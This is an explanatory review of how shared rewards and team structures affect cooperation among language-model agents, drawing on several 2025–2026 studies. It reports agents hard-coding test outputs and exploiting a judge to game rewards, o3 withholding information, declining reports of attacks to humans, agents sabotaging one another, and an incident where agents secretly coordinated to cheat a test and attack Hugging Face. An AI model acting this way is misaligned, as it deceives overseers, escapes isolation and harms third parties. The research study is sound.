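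In the stag hunt, eight agents each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. A hare is worth 4 tokens whatever the others do. A stag is worth more, but only if at least six agents choose it. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

This was a failure of coordination, since every agent would have earned more if they had all kept choosing the stag. The agents' written reasoning supports this reading. They mentioned the safety of the hare more often as training went on, but their language did not become more self-interested. One agent noted that only four of the eight had chosen the stag in the previous round and decided to take the guaranteed tokens. Like the learners in the climbing game, it preferred an action that gives a reasonable reward whatever its partners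 do.

In the public-goods game, each agent decides how much of its tokens to contribute to a common fund, and can free-ride on what the others contribute. Average contributions changed as follows:

| Training step | Share contributed, without punishment |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 200 | 51% |

The fall from 81% to 31% is large, but contributions at the end of training were about the same as at step 50, so training had no clear overall effect in this game. Agents at every stage of training started generously, but from step 150 onwards nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish one another for contributing too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training, which suggests that the model could cooperate but that how much it did so without punishment varied.

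Some measures of cooperation held steady or improved. In a fishing game, agents at all stages kept their catches close to the sustainable limit, and the fish stock never collapsed. In a game with two rival teams, agents spent 56% of their tokens harming the other team at step 50 but 10–12% towards the end. They kept most of the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team, and put almost nothing into a fund that would have helped both teams.

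The model's behaviour towards people outside the team also changed. Throughout training, it refused to take part in a simulated cyberattack organised by other agents, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the attack to a human team fell from 77% at step 50 to 3% or less from step 150 onwards. In a test where agents could take control from a human committee, none did, but the share of runs in which they raised concerns with the committee or an independent inspector fell from 100% to at most 7%. Reports of an unsafe product also fell, but then largely recovered. *Avalon-M1* suggests that agents may have stopped reporting because nothing in training rewarded it, but does not test this explanation.

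### The missing comparison

*Avalon-M1* doesn't show whether sharing the reward caused the higher scores, the increase in reviews or the decline in stag hunting. It has no comparison run in which agents were trained on individual rewards, and none in which a single agent was trained on the same environments with the same amount of computation.

Other explanations are plausible, and results from one training run can't rule them out. Any long reinforcement learning run might make a model reason more about its own payoffs, and agents in the stag hunt did write more reasoning late in training, about 1,100 words each, up from 700. The trading and betting tasks also used an objective that discouraged risky strategies, which might have made the model more cautious in the stag hunt too.

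A suitable comparison seems feasible because rewards in these environments arrive through particular tool calls, such as submitting code for testing. Designers could give each agent only the rewards from its own calls, train the same model for the same number of steps, and repeat the tests. An agent that only reviewed other agents' work would rarely receive a reward, so there would probably be fewer reviews. If reviews increased anyway, the shared reward would be a less likely explanation for them.

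### Designs that depart from a plain shared reward

Many designers don't rely on the team's result alone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* catalogues 84 works, 10 of which use a shared reward and 15 of which combine several kinds of reward. The selection isn't meant to represent the whole field.

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can direct up to 100 subagents. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the task and hands out the parts. It kept the subagents' weights fixed because it was unclear how to assign credit among them and training them was unstable. The orchestrator's learning problem is then close to a single-agent one, but the subagents can't learn to adapt to the orchestrator. If a better strategy requires both sides to change, as in the climbing game, training the orchestrator alone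 may never find it.

Joint training is the central idea of the method that Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, propose. They argue that an agent trained with an unresponsive partner may learn not to collaborate, and illustrate this with a simple game. In one version, two agents play for two rounds. Working alone earns an agent R_ind per round, while collaborating earns a smaller amount, R_col. But if both collaborate in the first round, each earns a larger amount, R_syn, in the second. An agent whose partner collaborates with probability π should collaborate only if

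π(R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col.

Suppose the three rewards are 1 for R_syn, 0.5 for R_ind and 0.3 for R_col. Collaborating is worthwhile if the partner does so at least 40% of the time. An agent trained with a fixed partner that collaborates 30% of the time learns to work alone and earns 1 point over the two rounds. Two agents that learned to collaborate would earn 1.3 each. In longer versions of the game, Park and colleagues found that agents trained together collaborated much more than an agent trained with a fixed partner.

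This argument shows that keeping one side fixed can limit what the other learns, but it doesn't apply directly to Kimi K2.5, whose subagents receive instructions and don't have to decide whether to collaborate.

MAPoRL trains language models to answer a question independently and then improve their answers through discussion. A separate model scores every answer. An agent's reward combines the score of its current answer with the average score of all the agents' later answers. When one round remains and there is no discounting, each part counts for half. If an agent suggests a promising but incomplete idea that scores 0.3, and everyone's next answer then scores 0.9, the agent's reward is 0.6. If it had given a safer answer that scored 0.5 but left everyone's next answer at 0.5 too, its reward would have been 0.5.

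The orchestration-traces survey classes the reward used by Park and colleagues as shared, but they describe their rewards as "aligned but not fully identical across agents". In the last round, an agent's reward under their formula depends only on its own answer. They also add incentives for correcting and persuading other agents. They report that training models together improved collaboration, while training them individually was not enough. This result supports joint training but does not test whether the agents should share a reward.

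DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reward is closer to a plain team reward. According to *Avalon-M1*, the model's designers added a collaboration bonus and a penalty for slowness to the reward for the team's result. This penalty is stricter than Avalon-M1's time limit, under which two teams that earn the same amount before the deadline get the same reward even if one finishes earlier.

Another option is to divide the team's score according to what each agent contributed. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with Shapley values, which average the difference an agent makes over every possible combination of teammates. The paper reports no experiments. The exact calculation would take a lot of computation, because a team of nine has 512 possible combinations and most would require generating part of the conversation again.

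### Gaming a collaboration bonus

A bonus for collaboration can reward agents for appearing to collaborate. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator trained on the sum

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish,

where r_perf is the reward for the task's result, r_parallel is a bonus for working in parallel, and r_finish is a bonus for subagents that complete their work. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the bonuses. Without a bonus, an orchestrator that has never used subagents successfully has little reason to start.

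Suppose the orchestrator solves 60% of tasks by itself, for 1 point each. If it starts unnecessary subagents, they get in the way and its success rate drops to 55%. But if using subagents earns a bonus of 0.1 per task, its average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The algorithm will then train it to start subagents it doesn't need, which the orchestration-traces survey calls pseudo-parallelism.

The bonus for finished work discourages the orchestrator from starting subagents and abandoning them. It is less useful against trivial assignments, which are easy to finish. It is better to check whether the parallel work saves time. If a job takes one agent 12 steps, three agents might do 4 steps each after 2 steps of planning, so the longest chain of steps is 6. If one agent still does all 12 steps after planning while the others do trivial work, the longest chain is 14, and the extra agents have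 slowed the job down. The Kimi K2.5 paper uses a measure called Critical Steps to distinguish useful parallel work from trivial assignments.

They also reduced both bonus weights to zero during training. In the example, the pointless subagents stop being worthwhile once the bonus falls below 0.05. OpenAI Five's designers similarly used individual rewards to help early learning, then moved to fully shared rewards. The bonuses can help an orchestrator discover parallel work, and the task reward then determines whether it continues. Removing the bonuses too early may leave the orchestrator working alone, while keeping them too long reinforces the use of pointless subagents. The survey found no established method for choosing when to reduce them.

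Other bonuses have similar weaknesses. Agents may write longer messages if a judge rewards discussion, or make unnecessary tool calls if each successful call earns a reward. In a study of ReMA, researchers scored every turn with a separate model that judges reasoning steps. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, and they attributed the collapse to the agents exploiting the judge.

Rewarding only the team's result doesn't prevent gaming either. In one of Avalon-M1's training tasks, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. This earned 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt earned 289. Under a shared advantage, a score like that reinforces everything the team wrote, including the work of any teammate still trying to build a real compiler.

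## Language-model teams told to pursue a common goal

Many language-model teams receive a common goal only through their written instructions. Experiments on such teams are only indirect evidence about shared rewards, because no training algorithm rewards the agents for the team's result. The agents may therefore neglect the common goal for reasons unrelated to how a reward is divided. But the experiments can show whether agents help one another when they know the goal and can see what their teammates need.

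### Information that costs nothing to share

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed the experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* to make helping as easy as they could. Ten copies of one language model act as office workers for 20 rounds. The office has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. A completed task brings in $10,000, and a new task replaces it. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, messages are free and unlimited, and a public directory lists who holds what. Every agent has instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

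The environment credits each task's revenue to the agent that submitted it, and everyone can see each agent's total. Sending information doesn't change the sender's total, so free-riding can't explain a failure to help. An agent that cared only about its own total would have no direct reason to help or to refuse, while an agent that followed the instructions would always help.

The best policy is for each agent to ask every holder for the information it needs, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it has the four pieces. Asking takes one round and submitting happens in the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, for a team total of 200. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, because copies of the information spread as the game went on.

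Language models did much worse, as the second column of this table shows. The figures are percentages of what the program achieved, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
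| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

All eight models date from 2025. The more capable ones didn't reliably score higher. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the maximum, while o3-mini, a weaker model from the same company, reached 50%. The correlation between this score and a general ability rating was only 0.16, though eight models are too few to estimate it well.

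### Unwilling or unable

A team can fail at this task because its members don't ask for what they need or because they don't answer each other's requests. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece from every holder, and the agents decided whether to reply. In the other, the agents decided what to request, and the system answered every request truthfully.

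Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the system made the requests and badly when the model had to make them, so it shared information when asked but was poor at requesting it. o3 showed the reverse pattern. It reached 95% of the maximum when the system supplied the replies, so it could request information and submit tasks, but it reached only 15% when the agents had to reply themselves.

An agent can do this much damage even if it answers most requests. In the ordinary condition, o3 truthfully answered about 60% of requests. If each reply independently has a 60% chance of arriving, all four pieces of a task will arrive in the same round about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

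The agents also wrote private thoughts each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the withholding was deliberate. At least some of it also involved a mistake about the rules, since another o3 agent planned to delay sending information to "retain what I need", although it would still have had the information after sending it.

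The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. Yadav and colleagues group it with o3, but in the ordinary condition it answered 95% of requests, and its thoughts almost never mentioned withholding. Its score also fell from 50% to 17% when the system automated the requests, which is odd if unwillingness was its only problem. In that condition, it answered 77% of requests and submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces, down from 95%. The system repeated its requests every round, and the agents may have struggled with the volume of messages, so this condition doesn't measure willingness alone. Some of o3's shortfall also came from submitting only 43% of the tasks it could have.

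### Protocols and bonuses

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was a short protocol that spelled out the best policy: request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. The second was a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece an agent shared. The third hid the individual revenue totals, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. These are the numbers of tasks that five of the teams completed:

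| Model | Original set-up | Protocol | Bonus | Totals hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. It gives even a self-interested agent a reason to share, so the result fits the view that o3 gave little weight to the common goal when its own total wasn't at stake. But the bonus also draws attention to sharing, so it may have worked partly as a reminder.

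The results only partly support Yadav and colleagues' suggestion that protocols help teams that lack competence and bonuses help teams that lack willingness. They class GPT-5-mini as unwilling, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol also nearly doubled o3's output, even though o3 answered slightly fewer requests than before (57%). It submitted 73% of the tasks it could have, up from 45%.

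Hiding the totals had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 132 tasks to 112 could be due to chance, because its results varied a lot between runs. The other teams improved, but the change removed three kinds of information at once, so their gains don't necessarily mean that comparing totals had made the agents competitive.

More time helped o3 a little. With 30 rounds, it completed 80 of a possible 314 tasks. Doubling the team to 20 agents doubled the possible output, but 20 DeepSeek-R1 agents completed slightly fewer tasks than ten did.

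### Building software together

Newer models have also had trouble working together, though on different tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with several generations of Claude models.

In one experiment on work that divides easily, Anthropic's researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. Agents using the model Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the team's flaws were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. The two groups found flaws at similar rates per token in the core code that both searched. The team's main advantage was therefore its freedom to choose where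 to search, although its members also built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the two methods complemented each other.

Agents had more trouble building something whose parts depend on one another. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine and submitted changes to a shared code repository as pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into the main version. Anthropic measured how many pull requests each team merged and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

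Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. The agents' changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned the work. Teams using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files relatively often and still merged most of their changes.

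Keeping to separate files isn't necessarily bad teamwork, since human programmers also divide up a project to avoid conflicts. Anthropic reports that every team's game was bad, so there is no sign that Sonnet 5's extra sharing produced a better one. Like a count of hand-offs between simulated cooks, the amount of shared code measures how much agents interact but not whether the interaction helps.

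Identical models may also find it hard to divide the work because they make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. The two taxis that share one strategy are the simplest example of this problem. Language models can resolve it by communicating, but only if they detect the duplication in time.

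### Facts spread across a group

In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts together favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss. Their members together had enough information to choose correctly, but the groups mostly settled on the option supported by the facts every member had. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

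That single agent is like a centralised controller, and the gap between its results and the groups' shows how much worse a team can do when its members have to pool what they know through conversation. Anthropic notes that members sometimes don't mention what only they know, or mention it but don't press the point once the others seem to agree. Psychologists have seen both problems in groups of people. Either would be a failure to collaborate even if every member wanted the group to choose well. The experiment didn't test a group in which all four agents saw every fact, so it doesn't show whether full information would also help a group.

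More capable models did better at this task, unlike in the office game. Mythos 5's lead suggests that some failures to share information will become less common as models improve, though its groups still chose wrongly about 15% of the time.

### Nobody's job

A team can also neglect a goal that all its members know about, because each assumes somebody else is responsible for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looks for it in teams of Claude models writing software.

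Each team had a manager and eight coders. The manager divided the project into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the coders could not message one another. In the main task, the team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The team's instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

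No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to favour. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even if the program treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445.

Teams favoured the cost goal more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. Missing more cases also saved money, so the teams' results were not simply worse. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows how the same model weighs the two goals when it is responsible for everything.

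Srinivasan and colleagues then used another language model to check the agents' transcripts for whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents, even though a team had nine members who could have done so. Coders tended to keep to their own parts of the program. The researchers point out that this is often sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its assignment can also do harm.

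To see how much of the gap these three behaviours explain, the researchers estimated how many more cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, first without and then with the behaviours taken into account. These estimates, in percentage points, combine all five models:

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught | After accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
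| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Most of that comes from the last one, attempting a fix, but this is so close to the final result that it would be expected to predict it. Testing alone accounts for about a quarter. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgements even though it was instructed to support every behaviour it recorded with a quotation.

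The changes to the team are better evidence, because the researchers controlled them. The most successful single change made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to alter any part of it. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, even though the instruction also told them to fix problems in one another's parts. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close it either, with or without a focus on safety. Giving one agent responsibility for safety worked better than giving it to all eight, as diffusion of responsibility would predict.

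A safety document that the manager wrote and shared with the coders also helped, probably by making them more cautious in their own parts of the program. It didn't lead to more testing. Combining the document with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy.

The results were less clear in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the difference only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead improved the ethical ratings of Opus 4.1's teams, but some other models' gaps were already small. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

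Each coder in these teams did its assigned work and saved nothing by ignoring the rest, so none was free-riding or a lazy agent in the usual sense. Instead, the team had left an important job unassigned. A shared reward for the finished program would penalise the team for that, and might teach agents to check one another's work, as Avalon-M1's agents increasingly did during training. These experiments involved no training, so they can't show whether it would.

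### Agents that serve different people

Teams face a further problem when their members work for different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where agents had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The best remedy varied. A team leader and clear priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget, while group food orders went wrong less often when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

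Some of these failures may come from users wanting different things, and a common goal would prevent those. Anthropic saw a more extreme case when it told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. They soon began sabotaging one another's work, although 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

### Agents that gave up their own success

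The clearest contrary evidence comes from agents that nobody had asked to cooperate. In an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, each agent had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They used this channel to look for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together.

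Some agents took on experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others useful information. METR found several cases of agents crashing or ending their own runs this way. It also concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The agents divided up the work and adapted to one another on a large scale without being told to cooperate.

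Many of these agents had little to lose by helping. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others that had nearly used up their budgets and sometimes pressing them hard. Recruiters also approached agents that believed they had already lost any chance of a passing score. Such an agent gave up almost nothing by helping. The same was true in the office game, but here the agents often helped.

METR describes experiments that carried a real risk and offered the participating agent nothing in return. One agent that took part called its decision altruistic. Another, which had originally proposed this kind of experiment, withdrew minutes before its own turn because it estimated that the experiment might have a 20% chance of spoiling its result, and the information gained was unlikely to matter. The agents therefore varied in their willingness to take risks for the group. METR can't say how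 common each attitude was, because the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts.

The online post *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* argued that even selfish agents might agree to such a scheme. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of passing, and one agent's sacrifice would raise everyone else's chance to 30%. If they choose which agent to sacrifice by lottery, each agent's chance of passing rises to 29.7%, so all of them should want the lottery. But the agent that loses has no selfish reason to go through with it, and nothing in the test forced it to. Its author later conceded that common forms of reinforcement learning probably wouldn't teach agents to keep such a commitment, and found the sacrifices "a bit mysterious".

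The agents may instead have been treating messages from other agents as instructions. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, another online post, proposes a way to distinguish this from concern for the group. The agents' sacrifices should depend on how much they expected the group to gain if they cared about it, and on what the recruiters asked for if they were following instructions. The post finds examples of both in METR's account.

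*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports that five models, observed in seven settings, often behaved as if they cared about other agents' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, and it helped more when it had less to give up. These results make it unlikely that o3's reluctance to share free information is typical of newer models, though the two studies used different tasks.

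Training on shared rewards is one possible source of this behaviour. The sociologist Or Rubin, of Tel Aviv University, suggested it as one of three hypotheses to explain the sacrifices, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). The others were that models learn to be agreeable, and so give in to persuasion, and that they absorb examples of solidarity from human writing. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it doesn't show which is right.
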